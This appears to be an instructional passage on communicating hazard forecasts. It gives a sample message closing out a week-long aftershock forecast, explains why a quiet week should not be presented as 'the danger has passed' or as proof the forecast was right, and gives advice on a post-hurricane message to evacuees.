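> Our 7-day forecast ended at 6 p.m. today. No earthquake larger than last Tuesday's magnitude 6.3 happened. We had forecast a 2% chance of a larger one, so about 98 in 100 weeks like this one should pass without one. We forecast 20 to 70 earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more, and there were 34. The chance of a larger earthquake in the coming week is about 1 in 300, compared with 1 in 5,000 in an ordinary week. You can return to your usual routine, but stay out of buildings that inspectors have marked unsafe. Our next forecast is on Tuesday 24 March at 6 p.m.

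After a quiet week, the agency should not say "the danger has passed", because that would be false and would repeat the mistake of L'Aquila. Calling the warning a "false alarm" would be unfair, because nobody said that the earthquake would come. The agency also should not claim success, since a quiet week is almost equally likely under a forecast of 2% and one of 0.2%. The count of small earthquakes is a better test of the forecast. Mizrahi and colleagues recommend showing forecast and observed numbers side by side because this can reassure people that the forecasts are accurate.

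If Quill came ashore at 105 mph, the closing message should also address the people who left. It could say that one in four such storms would have been much stronger, that nobody could tell which kind Quill was when zone A had to leave, and that leaving was the right decision. It should then say when the roads are safe and thank people for going, because many of them will have paid for two nights in a motel and will remember the bill when the next hurricane comes.
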